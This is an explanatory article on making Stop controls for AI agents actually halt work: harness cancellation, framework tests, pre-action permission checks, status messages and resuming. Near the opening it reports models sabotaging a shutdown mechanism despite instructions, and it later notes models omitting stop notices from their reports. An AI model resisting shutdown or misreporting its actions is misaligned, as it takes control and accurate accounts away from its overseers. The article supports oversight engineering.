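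These notices came from the server that the agent was working on, and a model might give more weight to a request from its own user. However, Munirathinam cites a 2025 experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which several models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their task. They did this in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

Munirathinam's harness checked for the notice only when a tool returned a result, which would be 80 seconds too late for the archiving tool. A harness has to end both its own loop and the work the loop has already started.

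### Stopping text that is on its way

When the harness closes the connection to stop a text answer, one provider may stop generating, while another may finish the answer and charge for it.

Some providers also accept background requests, which continue after the harness that sent them disconnects. To end one, the harness has to send a separate cancel request that identifies the job. If it only closes the connection, the model keeps working, and the harness may find a finished answer the next time it checks.

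How the provider handles a dropped connection matters most if it runs tools on its own computers as part of the request, because those tools may keep making changes after the connection closes. A developer should find out what the provider does and test it by disconnecting halfway through a request that uses such a tool.

Closing the connection can also restart the work. Harnesses normally reconnect after a network fault, and when Joshi cut a connection on purpose, the harness reported that it would retry in one second. If a harness closes the connection before recording that someone pressed Stop, its retry code may treat the closure as a fault and resend the request. Joshi lists a related bug in which the stop arrives during a wait between retries or a switch to a backup model, and the harness treats it as another failure.

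Some harnesses start simple read-only actions, such as opening a file, before the model has finished its reply. Stopping the reply has to stop these actions too. Otherwise an action can keep running under an identifier that the model never received, and nothing later in the conversation will refer to it.

### When a tool keeps running

Joshi stopped a run once while text was arriving, and it ended immediately. In three runs that tested stopping a command, a script sent Ctrl-C, the usual way to interrupt a program in a terminal, four seconds into a 30-second command. Each time, the harness immediately reported the command as "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end and made its change, and the harness waited for it to finish before exiting.

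The harness sent no new request to the model, so it had at least ended its own loop. But it exited with code 0, which conventionally means success. A script that had started the agent could therefore have recorded the interrupted job as complete.

A timeout failed in a similar way. In a single run, Joshi gave a command a three-second limit. The harness reported that the command had timed out, but it kept running, made its change and held up the turn for 45 seconds. Killing the whole harness worked better than either of these and stopped the command in all three attempts. All of these tests used a mode in which the harness takes one instruction and then exits, so they don't show how Stop behaves in its main window.

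#### Cooperative cancellation

A common reason for such failures is *cooperative cancellation*, in which a stop works only if the running code checks for the request and obeys it. The harness makes the request by setting a marker or sending a notification. A well-written archiving tool would check for a stop request after each newsletter and, if it found one, return the number archived so far, at most half a second after the request. A tool without that check would continue to the end of the list. Even a tool with the check may not reach it for a while, for example if it is waiting for a slow server.

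A tool that cooperates with a stop request can stop at a tidy point, without leaving a half-written file. But the Stop button then relies on everyone who wrote a tool for the agent to make it respond to the request.

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) shows that a job can still make changes after its cancellation has been reported. The example uses Temporal, a system for running long jobs that have to survive crashes. A job in Temporal can learn of a cancellation only if it sends "heartbeats", regular signals that it is still working. One job sent heartbeats and stopped without making its change. An otherwise identical job sent none and made its change after Temporal had reported the cancellation. Temporal's documentation explains this, so it is not a bug, but a person pressing Stop cannot tell which kind of job is running.

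Cancellation under the Model Context Protocol is cooperative too, since a tool's server may ignore the notification. Developers who connect a product to other companies' tools should assume that some of those tools won't stop. Before adding a tool, they can cancel it halfway through a batch of test items and count how many it completes.

The harness can forcibly stop a program that runs on the same computer. Joshi describes killing the process group, meaning the command and the programs it started. Killing only the command can leave the others running. In 15 of 88 runs, Joshi found that programs started by tools were still running one second after the harness had exited. Neither a forced stop nor a cooperative one can reach work that a tool has already handed to an outside service.

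For the inbox, these differences matter far more than how quickly the person presses the button:

| What happens after Stop at 70 seconds | Newsletters archived in the end |
|---|---|
| The tool checks for a stop after each newsletter | 140 |
| The tool never checks, and the harness kills it five seconds later | 150 |
| The tool never checks, and the harness only ends its own loop | 300 |
| The tool has already passed the whole list to the mail service | Up to 300, even if the harness kills the tool |

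The stop request may also take time to arrive. In *AIRLOCK*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) ran groups of agents across three sites. At the busiest site, the slowest 1% of control commands took about 2.3 seconds or more to arrive. In that time, four or five more newsletters would go out.

### What six agent frameworks do

Many developers don't write their own harness but use a framework, a library that supplies the loop, the approval questions and the cancellation. Khan mainly studied whether the controls in six agent frameworks do what their names suggest, and included Temporal as a side test.

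Khan set four conditions:

- While a run waits for approval, no action that the approval should hold back takes place.
- If the person rejects an action, it never happens.
- When a run resumes, each action happens at most once.
- Once the framework has reported a cancellation or a timeout, no further action from that run takes effect.

An action counts as having happened once it reaches its commit point. The frameworks don't formally guarantee any of this. Khan infers the conditions from the names of the controls, the documentation and the advice that developers give each other. For instance, LangGraph's documentation describes pausing "graph execution", which suggests that the whole workflow pauses, not just one part of it.

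For each condition, Khan wrote the smallest program that could break it and decided beforehand what would count as a failure. Khan replaced the model with ordinary functions, so the results depend only on the framework. A log recorded when each action happened and how many times.

| Framework | Another action ran during an approval pause | An action repeated after resuming | An action landed after cancellation | An action landed after a timeout |
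|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, from a separate thread | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, from a separate thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, from a separate thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, from a separate thread | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval before an action | Not tested | Yes | After the deadline, but before CrewAI reported it |

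#### Actions during an approval pause

All five frameworks that can ask a person for approval before an action let another action run while the request was pending. These frameworks can run several branches of a workflow at the same time, and an approval request pauses only its own branch. The other action took effect before the framework returned control to the program that would pass on the person's answer, so even an immediate refusal could not have prevented it.

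To find the limits of the problem, Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval point. During the pause, all 577 actions on other branches in the same step as the approval ran. The 363 actions that came after the approval on its own branch did not run, and neither did the 331 actions on other branches that were due in later steps.

In LangGraph, a pending approval reliably holds back the steps that come after it, but not those running in parallel. Whether that is a fault depends on what the developer intended. An email assistant waiting for approval of one reply can reasonably keep archiving newsletters that nobody wanted to check. But if the screen shows "Paused", people will think that nothing is happening. A developer who wants one approval to cover several actions has to place them all after it.

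#### How often real models trigger it

Khan then ran four real models through LangGraph 300 times each, looking for replies in which the model requested a consequential action, such as a transfer, together with a harmless lookup. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, the consequential action took effect during the approval pause.

| Model | Runs in which an action took effect during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
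| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 300 |

The figures measure how often each model groups its calls on Khan's three tasks, so the 18% is not a failure rate for approvals. Khan used tasks that tended to produce the pattern, and built the workflow so that the consequential action was placed alongside the approval instead of after it. With that layout, the action was almost certain to run without waiting for approval whenever the model grouped its calls, and it did so every time. GPT-4o gave similar results in two other frameworks, with 121 of 300 runs in LlamaIndex Workflows and 143 of 300 in LangGraph.js.

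On ordinary tasks, the models tended to look up information in parallel and then take consequential actions one at a time. Khan recorded GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline, written by other researchers. The models called for consequential actions in 71 replies and never combined them with a lookup. GPT-4o called for two or more such actions together in nine of the 52 replies in which it called for any, while Claude never did.

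When a task needs several independent changes, a model may call for them all at once. Khan chose five tasks that each needed two, such as releasing software and notifying the team, and GPT-4o called for both changes at once in all 500 runs. Such tasks aren't rare. In τ-bench, 45 of the 115 shop tasks and 15 of the 50 airline tasks need at least two changes. The inbox's 12 replies don't depend on one another either, so a model could easily call for several together.

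Khan therefore describes the gap as latent. Approvals usually seem to work because models usually act in sequence, but the framework doesn't require them to. A different model or a setting that encourages parallel calls could expose the problem without any change to the product's own code.

#### Actions that happen twice

When a paused run resumes, LangGraph and LangGraph.js go back to the first line of the function that asked for approval, so anything the function did before asking happens again. If one function sends the fifth reply and then asks about the sixth, clicking Allow sends the fifth reply a second time.

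LangGraph's documentation mentions this restart. It happened in all 1,000 random workflows, but actions that had already finished in other functions did not repeat. Developers can therefore avoid the duplicate by putting the approval request at the start of the function. LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK avoid it by saving the results of finished work and reusing them.

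A crash can also make an action run twice. Khan reported a LangGraph fault in which a finished action ran again after a crash at a certain point while the framework was saving its progress. This happened on one computer but not on another. Several other developers reproduced the fault.

#### Actions after a cancellation or timeout

All six frameworks had at least one case in which an action took effect after the program had been notified of the cancellation. The result depended on how the developer had written the tool. In Python, asynchronous code, which regularly returns control to the framework, stopped cleanly in the three frameworks where Khan tested it, but the same work on a separate thread continued. In LangGraph.js, even asynchronous code continued, because JavaScript can't interrupt it from outside. Identical Stop buttons could therefore stop one tool and leave another running,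 for a reason that neither the user nor the designer can see on the screen.

When an action ran past its time limit, LangGraph, LangGraph.js and Microsoft Agent Framework reported the timeout, but the action still took effect afterwards. CrewAI kept the calling program waiting until the action had finished, then reported the timeout. The OpenAI Agents SDK rejects a time limit on any tool it can't interrupt. This is the most transparent of the three designs, because the developer learns about the problem while building the product. A harness could apply the same rule to Stop by rejecting, or clearly marking, any long-running tool that can't be ended early.

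#### How far to trust these results

Khan's paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, who also offers software to fix the problems it describes. The frameworks may have changed since the tests. Khan collected 13 public reports from users of LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex, which give the findings some outside support. Six concern repeated work after resuming, two concern cancelled runs that continued, and five concern several approvals being open at once. None of those five describes an action taking effect while the person was still deciding, so the evidence for that problem comes from Khan's own tests.

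The basic tests don't require a model, so a team can write its own version for the release it uses and rerun it after every update.

### Checking just before each action

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a small program that runs separately from the framework. Each tool has to ask it for permission immediately before an action's commit point. SoundGate goes through its checks in a fixed order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses.
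2. If the same action has already gone ahead, it refuses the duplicate.
3. If the person has rejected the action, it refuses.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until the person decides.
5. Otherwise, it releases the action.

When Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with SoundGate in place, no action got through during a pause. In a separate trial on τ-bench, SoundGate released all 20 changes that it should have and added about a millisecond to each.

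A check like this makes the stop much less dependent on the tool's cooperation. An archiving tool that never looks for a stop request may keep running, but the check blocks its request to archive the 141st newsletter. This works only if the tool requests permission for each newsletter separately, because a single permission for the whole batch would cover all 300.

The check can recognise duplicates only if each action keeps the same name, such as "reply to message 6", every time it runs. The check would fail in a framework that creates a new identifier on every attempt.

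The main weakness is that if the developer forgets to route even one tool through SoundGate, that tool can bypass the check. Khan also tested ways to have the operating system block any network connection that doesn't go through SoundGate, so that a forgotten tool fails with an error and the developer notices. If SoundGate is unavailable, the tools must refuse to act, which halts the agent until someone restores SoundGate. For sending email, halting is usually better than continuing without a check.

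A team can build the same kind of check into its own harness. Some protection should still be outside the harness in case it hangs. Munirathinam lists such protections as killing the process, withdrawing the agent's credentials and cutting its network connection. Someone in Yue's position might be able to withdraw the agent's access from a phone, using the mail account's settings, so a product that works with email should tell people where to find those settings. Withdrawing access may not take effect immediately, because some services keep accepting an existing login for a while.

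### The order of a sound stop

Joshi's rules for Stop are a good basis for the whole sequence. Once the harness accepts a stop, no tool may start and no request may go to the model. The harness must withdraw open approval questions, stop any helper agents, tell the model only what is true, and exit with the correct code. Checking for a stop before every tool call and every model request prevents a tool from starting between checks, which can happen if the harness checks only once per step.

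Combined with the failures above, these rules lead to the following order:

1. Record the stop and who asked for it. The request should go ahead of any queued messages.
2. Block new tool calls, model requests and retries. Where tools ask permission for each action, block those actions too.
3. Withdraw open approval questions and ignore late answers to them.
4. Close the model's stream, and cancel the request at the provider if it would otherwise continue. Discard any half-written tool call.
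5. Ask running tools, background jobs and helper agents to stop.
6. Wait for a short, fixed time, and then kill whatever is still running, including programs that the tools started. If an action has passed its commit point, keep its connection open for the answer.
7. Find out what happened. Use results that arrive late, and check the outside service if a tool has given no answer.
8. Record an outcome for every tool call, and only then report that the work has stopped.

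The harness has to record the stop before it closes any connection, so that its retry code doesn't treat the closure as a fault. The record should also persist across restarts, or the harness may resume the job after a crash.

The harness has to block new work before it cancels the tools. If it cancels a tool while its own loop is still running, the model receives an error and may try to finish the job another way. With the archiving tool, the model could make a second call to archive the remaining 160 newsletters.

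The system should request a stop before killing a tool, because a tool that stops on request can finish its current item and return an accurate count. The deadline for stopping should suit the work. Five seconds is plenty for a tool that handles two newsletters a second, but a program that has to save a large file may need longer.

In the inbox, a cooperative archiving tool returns its count within half a second, but the mail server may take longer to report the status of the sixth reply. If the server hasn't responded after ten seconds, the harness can mark that reply as unconfirmed, complete the stop, and update the record if the server responds later.

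Timing can still cause occasional failures, because a stop may arrive just as a tool call starts. One of Joshi's stop tests failed once in ten runs, and he or she found no cause. A harness can reduce the risk by checking for a stop and starting the tool call in a single operation that nothing can interrupt. The call then either starts before the stop and appears on the list of work to end, or doesn't start.

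The model also needs accurate outcomes, because it will receive them with the person's next message. Joshi describes separate wording for calls that did not run, calls that did not finish and calls that another agent stopped, and wording that makes clear nobody refused the action. In the inbox, six of the reply calls "did not run", the archiving call "stopped after 140 of 300", and the outcome of the sixth reply is unknown. If the harness described all of them as "aborted", the model could send the sixth reply again when the person asked it to continue.

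## Showing that the stop has taken effect

After a stop, the harness has a record of what it ended, what finished and what is still uncertain, but the person knows only what the screen shows. If it shows the stop as complete too early, they may walk away while email is still going out, and if it does so too late, they may wait for work that has already ended.

### Three messages after one press

A press of Stop should lead to three messages, which become true at different times:

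| Message | What it means | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Press received | The screen registered the press | The person presses Stop |
| Stopping | Nothing new will start, but an action is still in flight | The harness records the stop and blocks new work |
| Stopped | Every action has ended or appears on a list of uncertain outcomes | Each running tool reports back, or the deadline passes |

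The interface should show "Stopped" only after the harness, the part of the system that runs the AI's actions, confirms that they have stopped. The program that draws the screen can confirm only that the user pressed stop. If the harness is on a server and the laptop's wifi has just dropped, the stop request may never have left the laptop. Even the harness has to wait for the archiving tool's result or check the mailbox before it can confirm that archiving has stopped.

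In Slack, the agent's text freezes when the user clicks stop, which can make the agent look stopped even if it is still working. Slack sends the app a list of the messages it froze. If the agent was doing something other than writing, the list is empty, and the app still has to stop that work.

Cloudera's *Stopping a workflow* describes a clearer sequence in Agent Studio, the company's tool for building and running AI agents. When someone clicks the red Stop button, it changes to "Stopping", then disappears once the workflow has ended, typically within seconds. This distinguishes "stopping" from "stopped", but someone who looked away for a moment can't tell from the missing button whether the workflow stopped, finished or crashed. The word "Stopped" could appear in the same space.

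One message can sometimes replace two. *Response time in man-computer conversational transactions* (Miller, 1968) gives the example of a computer that replies, in effect, "I've started doing your work". The person learns that the computer received the request, accepted it, interpreted it and is now busy. Such a combined reply must arrive as quickly as its most urgent message would have to arrive on its own. If the harness runs on the person's own computer and answers almost instantly, the button can change straight to "Stopping". Over a network, the answer may take too long, so the button should first show that it registered the press.

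### How quickly each message should appear

Miller, who worked at IBM, estimated acceptable delays for 17 kinds of exchange between people and computers. A key or switch should respond within 0.1 seconds. The kind most like a stop is a command to a system already running, such as a manager's instruction to switch suppliers in an automatic ordering process. The manager should learn within four seconds that the computer has interpreted the command, but confirmation that the change has been made could take minutes.

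Nielsen's widely used version from 1993 has three limits, which Coding Horror's *Speed Still Matters* quotes and links to Miller's paper. Applied to Stop, they lead to these rules:

| Limit | What it means for people | What the screen should do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | The response feels immediate | Change the button |
| 1 second | People notice the delay but keep their train of thought | Show "Stopped" if the work has ended, or "Stopping" if it hasn't |
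| 10 seconds | Attention starts to drift | Say what is holding up the stop, and let people do something else |

In *Time Scales of UX* (2024), Nielsen explains that a result that appears within 0.1 seconds feels like the user's doing rather than the computer's. If a Stop button takes longer to respond, people may wonder whether they pressed it properly and press it again.

If all the work ends within a second, "Stopping" would only flash past, so the screen can go directly to "Stopped". If the harness already has an unanswered email on its list, "Stopping" can appear at once.

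For waits of more than ten seconds, Nielsen recommends giving people an estimate of when the computer will finish. In the passage reproduced in UChicago WebDev's *Week 4*, he adds that feedback is especially important when the delay varies a lot. A mail server may respond in a fifth of a second or not at all, so a progress bar would be guesswork. But the harness has a deadline for the stop, so the screen can show "Waiting up to 10 seconds for the mail server". If a wait is likely to exceed 15 seconds, Miller advised letting people do other work and collect the answer when it suits them.

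The screen also needs a message for when the harness doesn't respond to the stop request. After a second without an acknowledgement, it could show "Trying to reach the assistant. It may still be working." Miller's limit for acknowledging a command is four seconds. In that time, the inbox assistant could archive another eight newsletters, and there is about a 1 in 3 chance that it would send another reply. By then, the screen should offer another way to halt the work, such as withdrawing the assistant's access to the mailbox.

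#### How firm the limits are

Miller called these figures "best calculated guesses" and wanted researchers to check them with experienced people doing real work. A writer on Web Performance Calendar reviewed the research because of doubts that the popular limits had much science behind them.

Forch and colleagues (2017) tested the 0.1-second limit directly by measuring the shortest delay that people noticed when using a mouse. It ranged from 0.034 to 0.137 seconds and averaged 0.065, according to Web Performance Calendar, so many people would notice a delay of 0.1 seconds. Two writers on the site disagree about whether this undermines the limit or supports it as a rough guide. The disagreement hardly matters for a Stop button, because the aim is to reassure people before they press it again.

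Nielsen (2023) argues in *The Need for Speed in AI* that the same response-time limits apply to AI tools because those limits depend on the human brain. But according to NYU Tandon's *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better*, a later experiment by Tan and Nov found that faster chatbot answers were not always better. They gave 240 people a chatbot that answered after two, nine or 20 seconds. This result doesn't justify a slow Stop button, because people waiting for an answer lose only time, whereas damage may grow while they wait for a stop.

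### The inbox, second by second

In the inbox example, the sixth reply is waiting for the mail server when the person presses Stop. The next few seconds might look like this:

| Time after the press | What happens | What the screen shows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | The screen registers the press | The button changes from "Stop" to "Stop requested" |
| 0.3 seconds | The harness has blocked all new work, and the archiving tool has reported that it halted at 140 | "Stopping. Nothing new will start. Waiting for the mail server to confirm 1 reply." |
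| 4 seconds | The mail server confirms that it accepted the sixth reply | "Stopped", followed by the summary |

No new action starts after 0.3 seconds, so the remaining 160 newsletters and six replies are safe. The harness has not yet received the mail server's answer about the sixth reply, so the person still doesn't know what happened to it. If the screen had shown "Stopped" after 0.1 seconds, they might have closed the laptop. A harness running on that laptop would then have lost its connection to the mail server and never received the answer.

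For most of the four seconds, there is nothing left to do but wait. The screen should make this clear, because "Stopping" with no explanation could just as easily mean that the assistant is still archiving.

### What the stop summary should say

A *stop summary* is the message after a stop that says what was done, what was not, and what is uncertain. If the mail server confirms the sixth reply, the summary could read:

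> **You stopped this task at 10:14.**
>
> Archived: 140 newsletters
>
> Sent: 6 replies, including 1 to Priya that was already on its way when you pressed Stop
>
> Not started: 160 newsletters and 6 replies

The screen showed five sent replies when the person pressed Stop, so the summary has to explain the sixth reply. Without the note about Priya, the assistant would appear to have sent another email after the stop.

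If the connection to the mail server fails, or the ten-second deadline passes without an answer, the outcome is unknown:

> **You stopped this task at 10:14. 1 reply needs checking.**
>
> Possibly sent: 1 reply to Priya. The mail server did not confirm it. Check before sending it again.
>
> Sent: 5 replies
>
> Archived: 140 newsletters
>
> Not started: 160 newsletters and 6 replies

The uncertain reply comes first because it is the only item the person has to act on. It should include Priya's name, because if it only said "1 reply", the person would have to search through a dozen conversations. "Check" should link to a useful starting point, such as the Sent folder. But some email programs save the copy there in a separate step after sending, so a missing copy doesn't prove that the reply never went out. The person may have to ask Priya to be sure.

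A third possibility is that the mail server rejects the message. The summary would then list five replies as sent and one as "not sent, because the mail server refused it".

#### Where the numbers come from

The harness should fill in the summary from its own records, using fixed wording, rather than ask the model to write it. Asking the model would start new work after a stop, and models in Munirathinam's tests sometimes left the stop notice out of their final reports.

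In *Slow AI*, Nielsen (2025) recommends that agents that run for hours have a log that records every attempted action and never overwrites earlier entries. An accurate summary requires a record of attempts as well as results. The harness writes one entry just before it sends a reply and another when the mail server answers. After a stop, any attempt without a matching result belongs under "possibly sent", even if the harness crashed between the two entries.

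The totals are a simple check on the harness's record. In the inbox, 140 archived newsletters and 160 untouched ones make 300, and five sent replies, one that may have been sent and six untouched ones make 12. If the numbers don't add up, the record contains an error, which the harness should report to the user.

Someone who returns to a long job after several hours may have forgotten exactly what they asked for, so Nielsen suggests reminding them of the original request and the main decisions made since. He also recommends showing which results people can reuse. If an agent has spent 15 hours collecting data and five hours analysing it badly, the person should be able to keep the data and repeat only the analysis. The message "Stopped after 20 hours" alone would make all the work look wasted.

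### Half-finished text

The screen should mark where a stopped chat answer broke off, though it doesn't need to list actions. A partial answer can mislead even if every word in it is correct. If a chatbot writes that two medicines are safe to take together, and the person presses Stop just before "unless you have kidney disease", the text on the screen looks like a complete answer.

The interface should mark a stopped answer directly after its last word, where a reader will see it, with a label such as "You stopped this answer here." The label should use different words if the answer ended because of a length limit or a lost connection. It should also stay in the saved conversation, since someone who rereads the answer later may not remember stopping it. Exported and shared copies should include the label too.

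Nielsen gives a similar rule for results that an agent shows before it has finished, with the example "Preliminary findings based on 40% of sources analyzed". After a stop, a research assistant could replace "Preliminary" with "Stopped" and keep the percentage, so that the reader can judge how much to trust the findings.

Half-finished code needs a stronger warning, because people often copy code without reading it to the end. The warning should appear next to the Copy button as well as under the last line.

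The harness also has to decide which text to keep. Some programs receive text faster than they display it, so when the person presses stop, several sentences may have arrived that they haven't seen. The simplest rule is to keep exactly what was on the screen and give the model the same text, with a note that the person stopped the response there. Otherwise, the person might ask about "the last point" and get a reply about a paragraph that never appeared.

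Microsoft 365 Copilot displays a message after someone stops an answer, as a screenshot on the software company Telerik's blog shows. In Teams, people can press Stop before the answer has started to appear, according to Microsoft's notice *Ability to Stop Copilot while it is generating a response* (2025). There is then no partial text to mark, and an empty reply could look like a fault. A line such as "Stopped before the answer began" would explain the blank space.

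### Messages for screen readers

A blind person can't see a button change colour or a summary appear. As Western Washington University's *Make status messages detectable semantically* points out, people who miss a status message may wonder whether the control they pressed worked. Someone unsure whether Stop worked might press it again or assume that the agent is still running.

W3C's *Understanding SC 4.1.3 Status Messages (Level AA)* requires developers to code status messages so that screen readers can announce them without moving the user's focus, the place on the page where keystrokes take effect. The rule doesn't require a product to display status messages, but it applies to any that the product does display. If an agent shows "Stopped" on the screen, a screen reader must be able to announce it without moving the focus.

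W3C says that when a "busy" message disappears, sighted people usually assume the system is ready, but a blind person may not know that anything has changed. A button like Cloudera's would have this problem. W3C's solution is to replace the message with a new one or, if that isn't feasible, to add text that only screen readers announce.

Programmers can choose how urgently a screen reader announces a message. According to guidance from the State of Minnesota, a screen reader reads out an "assertive" message immediately and a "polite" one at the next pause. Polite messages are suitable for "Stopping" and for an ordinary summary. A failed stop is urgent enough for an assertive message, such as "The assistant has not stopped. It may still be sending email."

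A screen reader can announce a polite message late if it is still reading a long answer. The page should therefore stop sending new answer text to the screen reader as soon as someone presses Stop.

Several coding details can also prevent people from getting the message:

- The part of the page that holds the message must exist before the text goes into it, according to Disability World's *Status Messages*. The programmer should add it, empty, when the task starts.
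- If the code marks only the number as new, a screen reader may announce "six" instead of "6 replies sent". W3C recommends marking the whole phrase.
- The message shouldn't take the focus or need closing, as Centre for Excellence in Universal Design's *Use live regions to provide screen reader descriptions for updating content* advises.
- If the Stop button vanishes while it has the focus, a keyboard user may lose their place on the page. The button can stay there, inactive, until they move on.

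W3C warns that too many announcements can make a program too "chatty" and recommends testing with users to find the right amount. The newsletter count changes twice a second, so announcing every change would drown out everything else. After a stop, two announcements are enough: "Stopping, waiting for one reply", and then the summary.

People who magnify the screen may miss a status message in a far corner because it can be outside the part they see. Placing the message beside the Stop button helps them and everyone else.

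### Sound and vibration

If people are looking at something else, a sound can alert them that a task has stopped. It should play when the work has stopped, not when they press the button, since they already know they pressed it. A phone can vibrate briefly to confirm the press, but people could easily mistake this for confirmation that the work has stopped. If the phone also vibrates when the work stops, the second vibration should feel clearly different.

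Few people will learn what each tone or vibration pattern means, and some can't hear or feel them or have turned them off. Each signal therefore needs accompanying text with the same meaning.

Nielsen suggests matching notifications to how urgently an agent needs the person's input, with immediate alerts only when it can't continue without it. On that principle, a clean stop that someone has just watched on the screen can be silent. An alert is worth sending when it's unclear whether an email was sent and the person has already left the page, because they might write to the same recipient again. The alert should include enough detail to be useful on a locked phone, although people may prefer to hide names there. For example, "Inbox stopped. Check whether your reply to Priya was sent" is much better than "Task needs attention".

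### Agreement between devices

A person may start the inbox assistant on a laptop and stop it from a phone. If each device works out the status for itself, the phone may show "Stopped" while the laptop shows "Running", and the person can't tell which is right. Both should get the status from the harness, which keeps the only official copy.

Status messages can arrive late or in the wrong order. If the harness numbers each change of status, a device can ignore an older message that arrives after a newer one. A phone that has been offline should fetch the current status when it reconnects. Until then, it should show when it last received a status, for example "Running as of 10:12. No connection."

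An old notification can cause a more serious error by stopping the wrong task. Suppose the person stops the inbox task on the laptop and then starts a new one. The phone still shows a notification for the old task, with a Stop button. If that button sends only "stop", pressing it will stop the new task. The request should identify the task to stop, so the harness can reply "Already stopped at 10:14".

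When two people share an agent, the summary should show who stopped it. Otherwise a colleague may think it crashed and start it again.

### When the screen is wrong

The screen can show "Stopped" while work continues, or a spinner after the work has ended. Both errors undermine trust, but a false "Stopped" does far more damage when the agent is doing something irreversible, because the person has no reason to intervene. They might even reply by hand to messages that the inbox assistant is about to answer.

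To prevent this, the screen should show "Stopped" only when it receives a message from the harness that includes an outcome for every action.

A spinner that never ends may mean the work has stopped but the final status update never arrived. For example, a Slack app might crash after halting its work but before changing its status. People may then keep waiting for work that has already stopped, or press Force stop on a task that has already saved its results. They may also learn to ignore the spinner, which is dangerous when the work really is still running.

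A time limit alone is not a safe fix for a spinner that keeps turning after the assistant has stopped. If the screen switches to "Stopped" after 30 seconds without a response, the assistant may still be working, which is a more harmful error than a stuck spinner. It is safer for the screen to request the current status from the harness and, if there is no reply, to show "Lost contact at 10:14. The assistant may still be working."

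The summary can also turn out to be wrong. The mail server might confirm the sixth reply a minute after the harness listed it as "possibly sent". The screen should then add a visible correction, such as "Updated 10:15: your reply to Priya was sent". If the screen only replaced the original text, someone who had already read it would probably never notice the change.

### Buttons that only make people feel in control

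A Stop button that changes appearance when clicked but doesn't end the work resembles a placebo button. CNN's *Illusion of control* describes examples such as pedestrian-crossing and lift buttons that may do nothing. The psychologist Ellen Langer told CNN that such buttons do have a psychological effect.

In *The illusion of control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues studied controls for social media feeds through interviews and an online experiment. People were more satisfied with their feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed didn't match their expectations, they often blamed themselves, even if the control worked at random.

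A larger study by a team that also included Vaccaro found a much weaker effect. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) had 762 American adults browse a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, some had an identical slider that showed a random selection, some had a button that swapped the first two threads, and some had no control. The biggest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was equivalent to about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with roughly one point in the 2018 study.

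One reason is that only 28% of the people with the fake slider used it. Among those who did, the estimated chance of feeling in control rose from 8% to 12%. Hsu and colleagues found a similarly small effect in follow-up experiments with 123 regular Twitter users.

Related research also suggests that people are harder to fool than the earlier work implied. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people. Some of the experiments probably involved choices like picking between lottery tickets with equal odds. Having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted unless it improved their chances.

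None of these experiments tested a Stop button, and the comparison with feeds is limited. People can't easily check whether a popularity slider has changed their feed, but they will eventually find out that an assistant sent six more emails after they pressed Stop. That may take hours, and in the meantime even a slight feeling of control could be enough for them to stop watching.

The finding about blame may matter more to designers than the one about satisfaction. If someone presses Stop and the emails go out anyway, they may conclude that they pressed too late. They then have no reason to report a fault, so a low number of complaints is poor evidence that the button works. The harness's log is better evidence because it shows whether any action started after the press.

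## Resuming, undoing and taking over after a stop

Once the inbox assistant has stopped, the person can continue the task, undo part of it, do the next part by hand or leave everything as it is. The first three options depend on details that the harness must save during the task. If the assistant archives 140 newsletters and the harness doesn't record which ones, nobody can reliably pick them out of the archive later.

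| Choice | In the inbox | What the harness needs |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Archive the other 160 newsletters and send the other six replies | A list of unfinished items, a record of every attempt and a working login |
| Undo | Move 140 newsletters back | The identity and old location of each one |
| Take over | Answer the next message by hand | A screen the person can use, and a way to find out afterwards what they did |

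People may want to combine these options, for instance by bringing the newsletters back but still sending the replies, so the screen should offer separate choices for each.

### Saving enough to continue

To continue, the harness needs the original request, any corrections, the unfinished items and a record of what it has tried. That record can come from the log used to write the stop summary, which has one entry made before each action and another for its result.

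Joshi tested a log of this kind by killing the harness partway through a command and then resuming the session. In all three attempts, the log contained the command, and the harness reported its outcome to the model as unknown. But after a crash, the harness also reports calls that never started as unknown. If the model had issued all 12 reply calls before a crash at 70 seconds, the person would have seven replies to check instead of one.

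The log can also lose its last entries in a power cut, because the operating system may not have written them to the disk yet. Joshi accepts that risk in the harness. Forcing each entry onto the disk is slower, but sending an email takes much longer than recording it, so the extra protection is probably worthwhile for emails.

In spot checks, Joshi found that a summary of the conversation dropped decisions people had made by clicking an option, because the harness stored clicks as tool results and not as the person's own words. If someone clicked "Leave the school's messages alone" and later resumed the task, the assistant could archive those messages anyway.

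Only one copy of the harness should continue a task. If a person presses Continue on both a laptop and a phone, two copies could each send the six remaining replies. Joshi's harness prevents this by locking the log so that a second copy can't start while the first is using it.

### How one reply could go out twice

Suppose the mail server accepted the reply to Priya, but the connection failed before the confirmation arrived. The log then contains an attempt but no result. If the harness resumes by sending every reply not marked "sent", Priya gets the same message twice. If the server had never accepted the reply, the log would look the same, and a harness that skips every reply it has attempted would leave her with nothing.

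Neither rule is safe, so the harness has to check whether the email was sent. It can give each email a unique identifier before sending it, save the identifier in the log, and search the Sent folder for it before continuing. If it finds a match, the email was sent. If it doesn't, the harness should hold Priya's reply and ask the person, and it can send the other six in the meantime. Many payment services make this easier by accepting an identifier with each request and ignoring repeats, but ordinary email doesn't guarantee this.

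Joshi describes a stricter approach where the chat accepts no new messages until the person has dealt with the unknown outcome. That would be sensible for a bank transfer but annoying for an email.

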